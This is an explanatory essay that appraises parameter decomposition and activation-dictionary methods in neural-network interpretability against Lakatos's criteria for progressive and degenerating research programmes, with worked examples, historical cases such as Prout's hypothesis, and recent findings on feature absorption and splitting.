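# Parameter decomposition as a research programme: an appraisal by Lakatos's criteria

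## Two ways of taking a neural network apart

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, in enough detail to predict or alter what the network does. Engineers design the training process, but nobody writes the procedure that the trained network carries out, and its builders usually cannot say what it is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. Researchers still disagree about how to break the network up. Most recent work has split up the numbers that a network computes while it runs. Parameter decomposition, which a small group at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research introduced in January 2025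 and later continued at the company Goodfire, splits up the numbers that training has fixed.

### Parameters, activations and neurons

A neural network computes by repeating a simple step. It multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by a table of numbers (a weight matrix), then applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The entries of the weight matrices are the network's parameters, or weights. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. The vectors computed along the way are the network's activations, which change from one input to the next. A neuron is a single entry in such a vector, usually one that has just passed through the nonlinear function.

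Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small transformer with four layers of each kind and about 67 million parameters. At each position, the model holds a vector of 768 numbers, which each MLP layer expands to 3,072 neurons and then shrinks back to 768.

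An obvious way to study such a model is to look at one neuron at a time and collect the inputs on which it is active. Sometimes these inputs have something in common, but often they do not. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in a vision model that is active on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. It is still unclear how serious the problem is. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested whether neurons have a single meaning. They found that neurons do about as well as the learned units researchers use in their place when only the strongest activations are considered, but noticeably worse across the whole range of activation.

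### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Many researchers assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space, so that an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, so if the network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap.

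Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained very small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present on most inputs, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent from nine inputs in ten, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

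Overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading taken along one direction picks up something from its neighbours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why interference is tolerable when features are rare. Take two features, each either 0 or 1, and store both in a single number by subtracting the second from the first. A ReLU applied to that number recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers the second. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because the stored number is then 0, just as it is when both are absent. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, both occur together on one in ten thousand. The scheme depends on the ReLU being nonlinear, since the best purely linear reading captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

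Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles to each other will produce two polysemantic neurons if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, although the features do not overlap and no information is lost.

### Dictionaries of activations

If features are directions, and there are more of them than neurons, a useful method must be able to find more directions than the space has dimensions. The sparse autoencoder does this. It is a small extra network that researchers train on recorded activations of the network they want to study. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, and its decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each entry of z:

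z = σ(Uh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c

Here σ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, the columns of D are the learned directions, and U, D, b and c are set by training. Training pushes the rebuilt vector ĥ towards h while keeping most entries of z at zero, so the autoencoder describes each activation with a few directions from a long list. Researchers then examine the texts on which each direction is active and try to label it. Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features in this way, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which was which scored the features as much easier to interpret than the neurons.

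A transcoder has nearly the same architecture as an autoencoder but a different target. The transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) receive the input of an MLP layer and predict that layer's output, whereas an autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives. Transcoders therefore imitate a piece of the computation, which makes it easier to trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. An earlier transcoder feature's direct contribution to a later one is its current activation multiplied by a fixed number that depends only on the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same kind of number to connect a feature in the small language model GPT-2 directly to the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring fragments included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so they could tell without consulting any example texts that the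 feature was for European surnames, mostly Polish.

An activation dictionary is a learned list of directions, called features, that reconstructs a network's activations with only a few features active at once. The main kinds are sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Some features add little new because they closely match a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that such features made up about half of those active at any time in the later layers of 13 published transcoders.

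Activation dictionaries also leave a gap that motivates parameter decomposition. As Sharkey and colleagues put it, dictionaries break up the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms but not the mechanisms themselves. A transcoder comes closer, but it imitates the original network using its own weights, so what we learn about those weights applies to the original only as far as the imitation is accurate. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* compares a model's parameters to program code. On that comparison, a dictionary is a well-organised record of the values a program computed, and one still has to work out which instructions produced them.

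### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition treats all the weights of a network as one very long vector. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed to write this vector as a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components, so that any one input requires only a few of them. Their example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may belong to many neurons in several layers, but Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector in parameter space implements the fact. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on a prompt that requires the fact, while subtracting the vector entirely should make no difference on any other prompt.

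Many ways of writing a network's parameters as a sum of components do not help explain the network. A sum whose only term is the whole network is accurate but explains nothing. Splitting the network neuron by neuron is also accurate, but the description is needlessly long and its parts are polysemantic. The method therefore has three requirements besides a correct total: each component should be simple, each input should require few components, and removing any combination of the others should not disturb the output. A component that meets these requirements is a candidate for a mechanism, meaning a part of the learned computation that the network uses on some inputs and not on others.

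A matrix with four entries is enough to show how this works. Call the matrix W and write it as the sum of two parts, A and B:

```
    W              A            B
[ 1   1 ]      [ 1  1 ]     [ 0   0 ]
[ 1  -1 ]  =   [ 0  0 ]  +  [ 1  -1 ]
```

Each part has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column of numbers and one row of numbers. A is (1, 0)(1, 1)ᵀ and B is (0, 1)(1, −1)ᵀ, where the raised T marks a vector written as a row. A rank-one matrix uvᵀ applied to an input x gives u multiplied by the single number v·x, which measures how far x points along v. Researchers say that the matrix reads from the direction v and writes to the direction u. It makes a good elementary piece because it can do nothing else.

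On the input (1, 1), A computes 1 + 1 = 2 and returns (2, 0), while B computes 1 − 1 = 0 and returns (0, 0). The output of W is their sum, (2, 0). Ablating a part means removing it or scaling it down to see whether the output changes. Here, removing B or scaling it down by any amount leaves the output at (2, 0). On the input (1, −1), W returns (0, 2), which comes entirely from B, so A can be removed without changing the output.

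The individual entries of W do not reveal this division of labour. All four are nonzero and of equal size, so a search for negligible weights would find none. Deleting any one of them changes the output on (1, 1), although deleting both of B's weights together does not. Studying the input neurons separately would not reveal the division of labour either, because the two inputs are the features at 45 degrees described earlier, and each neuron takes part in both.

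In this particular matrix A and B are simply the top and bottom rows, and one could still describe each of them as a group of weights. A small change removes even that option. Let A write to both outputs, so that it becomes (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ, and leave B as it was:

```
   new W         new A          B
[ 1   1 ]      [ 1  1 ]     [ 0   0 ]
[ 2   0 ]  =   [ 1  1 ]  +  [ 1  -1 ]
```

The input (1, 1) now gives (2, 2), and B still contributes nothing. But the 2 at the lower left is the sum of a 1 from A and a 1 from B, and the 0 beside it is the sum of a 1 from A and a −1 from B. No selection of entries from the new matrix yields A. A mechanism therefore need not be a subset of the individual weights, and two mechanisms can share every weight they use. Bushnaq and colleagues refer to the "subset" of parameters that an input requires, but they put the word in quotation marks and say they mean it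 loosely.

A part can also be dispensable when its output is not zero. For the input (1, 2), the original W returns (3, −1), and the −1 comes from B. If a ReLU follows, the −1 becomes 0, so the result is (3, 0) with or without B. Whether a part matters on a given input depends on everything that comes after it, so the method has to test this by running the whole network.

The weights alone don't determine how to split W in this example. W is also the sum of its two columns, (1, 1)(1, 0)ᵀ and (1, −1)(0, 1)ᵀ, both of which are necessary on the input (1, 1). If the network only ever received the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the columns would be the better split, since one of them would suffice each time. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, raise the same problem for the matrices of real language models. They resolve it by tying each part to a feature that it reads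 or writes, which reintroduces activation dictionaries. Bushnaq and colleagues rely on ablation over a large sample of text, and use training to search for parts such that each position in the text requires only a few.

For a real network, a component as long as the full list of weights would take as much memory as the network itself. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which they call subcomponents. They can add together subcomponents that act as one to form a larger component. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition. Their 67-million-parameter model had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, with an average of 205 needed at each position in the text.

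### A method without a settled theory

The approach has gone through three main versions since January 2025, and its demonstrations are small. One of the more striking is in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026). Python programmers usually abbreviate the library numpy to "np" and pandas to "pd", and language models learn to complete code the same way. Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the directions that a few subcomponents write to, which made a model give each library the other's abbreviation, with very little effect on other text. The model had 85 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables, and they call it tiny compared with leading systems.

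Both approaches rest on unsettled concepts. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and did not firmly commit to any. Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that one would first have to accept that the kind of mechanisms they seek exist in networks larger than toy models. Sharkey and colleagues judge that current decomposition methods in general lack solid theoretical foundations. In a toy network, researchers can check the parts a method finds against a known answer, but they have no such answer for a language model. When a decomposition of a language model goes wrong, the cause may be the idea, the training recipe, or a network with no clean parts to find. We therefore need a way to judge a young approach that has produced methods and small demonstrations but no settled theory.

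## Lakatos's criteria for judging a research programme

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, wanted a standard for scientific work that did not require a theory to fit all the known facts. He was responding to a dispute between Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn. Popper thought that scientists should say in advance which results would refute their theory, and give it up if those results appear. Kuhn pointed out that scientists seldom do this. For long periods they treat a failed test as a puzzle, and they doubt the experimenter's skill before they doubt the theory. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, largely agreed with Kuhn about the history. He argued that every theory has known counterexamples from the day someone proposes it, so a counterexample alone cannot be a reason to drop it. But he thought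 one could still tell a reasonable defence of a theory from a stubborn one by looking at what the defence leads to.

### The hard core and its protective belt

Lakatos appraised series of theories, because a single theory seldom implies anything observable by itself. Newton's laws do not tell an astronomer where Mars will be tonight. She also needs the masses and positions of the planets, a theory of how her telescope works, and the assumption that nothing else is interfering. If C stands for the central theory, A₁ to Aₙ for the additional assumptions and O for the expected observation, a failed test has this form:

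```
If C and A₁ and A₂ and ... and Aₙ, then O.
Not O.
Therefore at least one of C, A₁, A₂, ..., Aₙ is false.
```

When a test fails, logic alone does not determine which assumption is false. The members of a research programme agree beforehand not to blame C. The assumptions they protect in this way are the programme's hard core, and the additional assumptions, which they revise instead, are its protective belt. Lakatos called the rule against blaming the core the negative heuristic. The positive heuristic is the programme's plan for which problems to take up and how to improve the belt.

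In Lakatos's account, Newton's work on the planets followed such a plan. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed point-like sun. His own third law ruled this out because the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets but ignored the forces between them, replaced the points with balls, and later made the balls spin and let the planets attract one another. Most of these changes were not responses to observations. Newton knew that his early versions were false and roughly what would replace them, so he would have learned little from seeing one refuted. The same allowance seems fair for a method first tried on toy networks, provided that its inventors have some idea of what comes next.

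### Three kinds of progress

If researchers could protect a programme's core without conditions, they could excuse any failure. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, set two conditions. A series of theories is theoretically progressive if each new theory keeps the successes of the one before and predicts some novel fact. It is empirically progressive if observation or experiment then confirms some of these predictions. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating if it does not.

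In the 1968 paper, each revision must add testable content, but confirmation need only come intermittently. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, observes that "intermittently" has no time scale, which is why Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend could ask why one should not always wait a little longer. Branahl proposes a neutral category, "stagnant", for programmes in fundamental physics that cannot carry out the experiments they need. Researchers who study neural networks rarely have this excuse, since they can inspect and alter every number in the system.

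Lakatos also restricts what counts as additional content. If we know that one swan is white, he remarks, the claim that all swans are white brings no progress, because it leads only to the discovery of more white swans. A new fact must be improbable, or even impossible, given what people believed before. Running a method on a second network and getting the same sort of output would not normally count as a new fact.

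A programme can also make heuristic progress, which means that its revisions follow from its plan instead of being patches found by trial and error. In 1968 Lakatos used "heuristic power" to mean how many new facts a programme had produced and how well it could explain its own refutations as it grew.

### Prout's hypothesis

Lakatos's favourite example of a programme that survived its refutations is William Prout's. In 1815 Prout, writing anonymously, proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, taking hydrogen as 1, because he thought all atoms were compounds of hydrogen atoms. He knew that many measured weights did not fit. Chlorine, for example, came out at about 35.5. He blamed impure samples, and his followers set out to purify the elements better. The whole-number rule was their hard core, the assumptions by which chemists judged a sample to be pure were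 the protective belt, and better purification was the plan.

The figure of 35.5 counts against Prout only if the sample is a pure element. To conclude that it is, chemists relied on another theory, that whatever is left after all the standard purifying procedures must be pure. The measurement therefore brought two theories into conflict, and chemists had to decide which to revise.

For decades Prout's followers overturned one theory of purification after another without reaching whole-number atomic weights. The chemist Jean Stas gave up and concluded in 1860 that the hypothesis had no foundation. Jean Marignac replied that Stas's experiments were perfectly exact but that imperfect methods might still explain the discrepancy. In the 1880s William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages. He proposed new ways of separating the mixtures that could be tested but turned out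 to be wrong.

The answer came after 1910 from Ernest Rutherford's school, which was working on a different problem. Two forms of an element can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ in weight. Natural chlorine is roughly three parts of a form with weight 35 to one part of weight 37, so its average weight is about 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5. Chemists had wrongly assumed that chemical methods can always separate two pure elements, though hardly anyone had thought to state this assumption.

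In later papers Lakatos distinguished three senses in which a revision can be ad hoc, one for each kind of progress. A revision is ad hoc in the first sense if it adds no testable content. For example, a chemist in 1860 could have saved Prout's rule by declaring that only substances with whole-number weights count as "pure elements". Chlorine would no longer have been a counterexample, but nothing new would have followed. Rutherford's school also changed the meaning of "pure element", but their change implied that some physical process should split chlorine into two gases, which might have turned out false. A revision is ad hoc in the second sense if it adds testable content but none of it holds up, as happened with Crookes's proposals. A revision is ad hoc in the third sense if it works but does not belong to the programme's plan. An example would be a formula that is adjusted to match the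 known weights and happens to give the right weight for the next element too, but has nothing to do with atoms being built from hydrogen.

Lakatos concludes that there was never a good reason to eliminate Prout's programme. He wrote knowing that its core had turned out to be nearly right, since the weights of individual isotopes are very close to whole numbers. A chemist in 1886 had little to distinguish the programme from a hopeless one. The case shows that persistence can be reasonable, but it does not show that persistence solved the problem, because the decisive step came from outsiders.

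Verdicts made without hindsight can be badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives an embarrassing example. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that scores had risen greatly between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. A verdict of this kind describes a programme's record up to a certain date, and later results can change that record.

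### What counts as a new fact

All of this depends on what "novel" means. *The Paradox of Predictivism*, by Barnes, compares the three main accounts philosophers have given. On the temporal account, which Barnes attributes to Lakatos's 1970 paper, a fact is novel if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed. On the heuristic account, proposed by Elie Zahar in 1973, a fact is novel if the theory was not built to fit it; philosophers often call this use-novelty. On the theoretical account, proposed by Alan Musgrave in 1974, a fact is novel if no rival or earlier theory already explains it. Lakatos's own wording does not fit the temporal account neatly. He wrote of facts that are "hitherto unexpected", but also of facts that the earlier theory makes improbable or forbids, which is closer to Musgrave's account.

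Mercury's orbit led Zahar to propose his account. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slowly, and by slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known about the excess for decades when Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it in 1915. On the temporal account, explaining a known fact did not help make Einstein's programme progressive, which struck most people as absurd. The excess was novel on Zahar's account because Einstein had designed the theory to solve other problems, and on Musgrave's because Newton's theory did not explain it.

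The heuristic and theoretical accounts can also disagree. If Einstein's theory had contained an adjustable number, and he had set it to fit Mercury's orbit, the orbit would still count as novel on the theoretical account, because Newton's theory failed to explain it. It would not count on the heuristic account, because Einstein would have used it to construct his theory. The reverse holds for a future return of Halley's comet, calculated from Einstein's theory. Nobody has observed it yet and Einstein did not use it, but Newton's theory predicts the return at practically the same time.

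| Fact, as a success for Einstein's theory | Unknown at the time? | Not used in building the theory? | Not expected from Newton's theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's orbit | no | yes | yes |
| Mercury's orbit, if Einstein had adjusted the theory to fit it | no | no | yes |
| A future return of Halley's comet | yes | yes | no |
| The amount by which the sun bends starlight | yes | yes | yes |

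Lakatos accepted Zahar's amendment in his last paper, published after his death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his amended definition also requires that no rival programme predicts the fact. This combination suits a comparison between parameter decomposition and activation dictionaries, because a result that activation dictionaries would also have led us to expect cannot favour parameter decomposition over them, however surprising it was when first observed.

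### Prediction and accommodation

A theory accommodates a fact if its author built it to fit that fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. In describing this long-standing disagreement, Douglas and Magnus's *State of the field* (2013) lists Leibniz, Whewell and Duhem among those who preferred prediction, and Mill and Keynes among those who did not.

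Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table is a standard example. It arranged about sixty known elements and left gaps for others, including gallium, scandium and germanium, which chemists later found. Predictivists hold that these few discoveries supported the table more than the same number of known elements did. Mendeleev could have rearranged the known elements until they fitted, even if the table reflected nothing real, but he could not do this with undiscovered elements. A closely related worry is overfitting, where a theory with enough adjustable parts matches the accidents in its data as well as the regularities, and then fails on new data.

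Critics of predictivism argue that the logical relation between evidence and theory does not depend on what the theorist knew or intended. Someone who found the periodic table with no record of when Mendeleev drew it up would still have the same table and the same elements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* mentions Peter Achinstein's suggestion that predictivism only seems plausible because other things differ between prediction and accommodation, such as how scientists selected the evidence. Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, denies that the order in which theory and evidence appear matters in itself, but holds that it matters whether a theorist used the evidence to construct the theory.

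Worrall's position seems the most useful here, because people design machine-learning methods by repeated adjustment. One practical drawback, which Finnur Dellsén raised in 2025, is that someone assessing a theory may be unable to tell whether its author used a given piece of evidence. A paper that describes only a successful training recipe does not show how many others its authors tried, or which results led them to change their approach.

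Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, apply the distinction between prediction and accommodation to trained models. They trained a network to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using tissue images from one Dutch hospital. The network gave a randomly chosen cancerous image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one 98% of the time on new slides from the same hospital, and 94% of the time on slides from a second hospital, which stains its tissue differently. Machine-learning researchers would call both results predictions. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that correct answers on the first hospital's new slides are accommodations, because training had selected the network for exactly the patterns those slides share. They place answers on the second hospital's slides somewhere between prediction and accommodation. The network was also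 more likely to be wrong about images far from its training data, for which a correct answer would have looked most like a prediction.

This may be too harsh on the ordinary practice of testing on new data, which at least rules out memorisation. But it applies to both ways of taking a network apart. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild activations, and a parameter decomposition so that a few parts reproduce the network's output. If either succeeds on more text of the same kind, it has done what it was trained to do. A prediction has to concern something outside the training objective, such as the effect of editing one of the parts.

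### Whether a tool can predict anything

One might object that Lakatos's criteria do not apply to parameter decomposition. A decomposition method is a procedure that takes in a network and returns a list of parts. Like a microscope, a procedure is neither true nor false, so it predicts nothing, and we should ask only whether it is useful.

Any set of components that adds up to a network's weights is arithmetically correct, and finding a way to reach a lower training loss improves the procedure but doesn't necessarily teach researchers anything about networks. But researchers who use parameter decomposition also say that the components are mechanisms, and this claim about networks could be false.

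Lakatos made a similar point about telescopes. If astronomers test a theory of gravity on a distant system that only radio telescopes can detect, they rely on a theory of radio optics to turn the signals into positions. Galileo's opponents were right, he adds, that Galileo's observations of Jupiter's moons depended on a theory of optics that barely existed. What an instrument shows is a fact about the sky only if the theory of the instrument is good enough. In the same way, the output of a parameter decomposition tells us about a network's mechanisms only if several empirical claims are true:

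- The network contains parts that meet the method's own requirements: they are simple, each input needs only a few, and removing the rest makes little difference.
- Editing a part changes the behaviour that depends on it and leaves other behaviour mostly alone.
- The parts belong to the network and not to a particular training run, so separate runs should find much the same ones.

All of these claims could be false even if the software worked perfectly. For instance, a network might use most of its weights on every input in a way that no sum of simple parts can capture. Training would still return a list of components, but each input would need a great many of them. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested the claim about editing by making a model swap the abbreviations for numpy and pandas. Activation dictionaries depend on parallel claims, including the assumption that a few directions are enough to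 describe each activation.

A method described as a tool must still be compared with other tools. In *String Theory and General Methodology*, Johansson and Matsubara (2009) considered how someone who regards all theories as tools for calculation would judge string theory, which treats particles as vibrations of tiny strings. They concluded that such a person would find it no better than the tools physicists already had, because it had produced no new testable predictions. Likewise, a supporter who falls back on defending parameter decomposition as useful has to name something it lets researchers do that dictionaries do not.

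Lakatos also judged work that made no empirical predictions. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each problem led him to further problems, until he was writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. He solved many of these problems, so the work looked successful. Lakatos called it degenerating because, in extreme cases of this kind, people solve only the problems that their own earlier attempts created. A line of methods can degenerate in the same way if each version mainly repairs faults in the last.

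### A precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have already applied Lakatos's criteria to a programme built around a way of modelling. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) appraises the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. Critics had argued that these networks are false models of human vision because they can misclassify an image after changes too small to mislead a person. Doerig and colleagues replied that this refutes particular networks, not the programme. In their account, the hard core is the view that the brain's computations are best understood by modelling them in artificial networks, and the belt contains the hypotheses about which network suits which part of the brain.

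They judged the programme "highly progressive". Much of their evidence concerns revisions that improved the fit to the brain. Early vision networks passed signals in only one direction and did not match how neural responses develop over time. Adding feedback connections improved the match. Early networks also needed millions of labelled images, which children do not receive, but researchers later found that networks trained without labels match brain activity about as well.

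These are real improvements, but researchers made them in response to known failures, so alone they are closer to accommodation. Two other results are stronger evidence of progress. Several groups used networks to design images that made particular neurons in animals fire faster than any natural image had. Bao and colleagues reduced the internal responses of a network trained to classify objects to a few dimensions. The same dimensions described how cells respond in a region of the macaque brain that processes objects, including patches whose preferences nobody had been able to identify. As Doerig and colleagues describe it, this result appears to be novel in all three senses.

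The appraisal shows that a programme can have a modelling approach at its core and still make predictions that might fail. It also has weaknesses that a similar appraisal should avoid. Doerig and colleagues work in the programme they are judging, and they do not put a rival through the same tests. They classify every difficulty they discuss as a "signpost", which points to improvements, rather than a "roadblock", which the programme cannot overcome. But if the definition of a roadblock depends on what researchers will manage later, nobody can recognise one at the time. Doerig and colleagues themselves report that networks which perform better on engineering tasks no longer predict neural firing better, and that by one measure agreement with the brain's visual hierarchy has been falling.

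### Questions for each revision and each result

It is safer to fix the questions before looking at the record, and to put the same ones to both programmes. For each revision of a method:

1. Which assumption did the researchers change, and did they leave the hard core alone?
2. Does the new version imply anything testable that the old version did not?
3. Has anyone tested those implications, and did any of them hold up?
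4. Did the change follow from the programme's plan, and does it address a problem that existed before the method did?

For each reported result:

5. Did anyone know it beforehand?
6. Did the researchers use it in designing, training or adjusting the method?
7. Would a supporter of the rival programme have expected it anyway?
8. What else does the test take for granted, and could an error there have produced the same result?

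## What the activation-dictionary programme holds fixed and what it revises

Nobody has published a list of the assumptions about activation dictionaries that researchers would refuse to give up. We have to infer the programme's hard core from what its members kept when results disappointed them. Four premises seem to cover it:

1. A network computes with features, which stand for properties of the input or for steps in a calculation.
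2. Features are directions in activation space.
3. Few features are active on any one input.
4. A sparse dictionary trained to rebuild activations recovers the features that the network itself uses.

### How firmly researchers hold the premises

Researchers seldom argue for the premise that networks compute with features, although they still lack an agreed definition of a feature. Sharkey and colleagues allow that superposition, too, may turn out to be a useful picture but not a true one. The premise about features is so loose that it is hard to say what result would refute it, and in practice the programme's members have left it unchanged.

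Researchers call the premise that features are directions the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version, that networks represent some concepts as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all concepts this way. The weak version has good support. For example, researchers can often detect a concept with a linear probe, a simple classifier that measures how far an activation points along one learned direction. The strong version is false for at least some networks. Members of the programme have already amended the hypothesis once. Early statements gave each feature a single dimension, but researchers later found features that need more. In 2024 Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic restated the hypothesis without that requirement. In their version, combining two concepts corresponds to adding their vectors, and a more intense concept has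 a longer vector.

Superposition works only if features are rarely active, so sparsity is partly a claim about networks. Dictionary training also assumes that the descriptions people find meaningful are those with few active parts. Sharkey and colleagues doubt this second assumption. In the limit, the sparsest dictionary has one entry for every piece of data, which explains nothing. Researchers treat the number of active features as a setting to adjust, often from 20 to 320, rather than as a value that evidence from a network could refute.

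The premise that dictionaries recover the network's own features connects the method to the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) calls this premise fundamental. Researchers in the programme have been more willing to test it than any of its other premises, and some have since dropped it.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Some researchers went further than these premises require and adopted the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that a network represents everything it has learned as directions, each with one meaning a person could understand. If this is true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole computation, and one could check a model for dangerous behaviour by reading through it.

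There are good reasons to doubt it. A network might store a count of how often it has repeated an operation. If that count corresponds to nothing in the input or output, nobody could label it by looking at example texts. A system can also follow a rule without storing the rule anywhere. For example, a chess program that selects a move because a long search ranked it highest stores the result of the search, but no single part of the program represents the reasons for the move.

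Dictionaries can be useful even if the hypothesis is false, because a method can find some of a network's features without finding everything the network does. But the common practice of grading dictionary features one at a time, by how easily someone can label them, assumes that something close to the hypothesis is true.

### Splitting, absorption and error

The programme's best-known anomaly appeared in one of its founding papers. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the source of the 4,000 features described earlier, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) widened their dictionary in steps from 512 entries to more than 131,000. A single feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary letters and digits, became three features with subtler roles. Researchers call this feature splitting, and they disagree about whether it is a fault. Someone may want separate entries for capital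 and small L, but if the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, we cannot use the dictionary to count the network's features. Patrick Leask and colleagues doubled a dictionary's size and found that only a third of the larger dictionary's entries represented new concepts.

Feature absorption is harder to explain away. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described it and traced it to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions of length 1 at right angles. The word "short" starts with S, so its activation is the sum of both. A dictionary with one entry for each direction needs both entries, each at strength 1, to rebuild that activation. If the entry for "short" points along the sum instead, it rebuilds the activation exactly on its own, at strength √2 ≈ 1.41. Training penalises either the number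 of active entries or their total strength, and the second arrangement incurs a smaller penalty on both measures. The entry for "starts with S" therefore stays inactive on "short", although it is active on most other words that start with S.

Chanin and colleagues found this case in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. When they ablated the entry for "short", the model became much less likely to name S as the word's first letter. After they removed only the part of that entry that pointed along "starts with S", ablating the entry had no significant effect. They found absorption in every one of the several hundred dictionaries they tested.

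They also built a toy version with four known features, each a direction and rarely active. The dictionary recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. The first three premises were true by construction, so the error had to be in the claim that dictionaries recover the network's features.

Some concepts take up more than one dimension. Several language models, for example, arrange the days of the week around a circle. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that an accurate dictionary must split such a feature across several entries if it allows fewer active entries than the feature has dimensions. If only one entry can be active at a time, the dictionary has to place entries around the circle and use the nearest. With n evenly spaced entries, the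 largest error is sin(π/n) times the radius, so the dictionary needs 32 entries to keep the error below 10% of the radius, even though the network represents the circle in two dimensions.

Dictionaries also leave out part of each activation. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a dictionary of 16 million entries. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computation. A linear function of the original activation can predict much of the missing part, so the missing part is not just noise.

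Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery on a larger scale, using artificial 100-dimensional activations generated from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Each dictionary had as many entries as there were features. When all features were equally common, one design (TopK) recovered 99.9% of them, while another (BatchTopK) recovered only three but still accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent features.

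Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with partly random ones, in which they held some of the parts at or near random values. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 on how easily an automated judge could interpret their features, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 on targeted edits to the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72. Trained features may still be meaningful, but these scores are poor evidence that they are. Researchers had relied on such scores to decide which dictionaries were better.

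### Revisions to the protective belt

Researchers have mostly responded to these failures by changing how they build and train dictionaries. Early dictionaries were trained with an L1 penalty, which keeps features sparse by penalising the sum of their strengths but also weakens the features that are present. If a feature has true strength a and training minimises (a − z)² + λz, where λ sets the size of the penalty, the best value is z = a − λ/2, which is always too low. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues addressed this in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* with a design that computes separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. Other designs changed the activation function. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold, and TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

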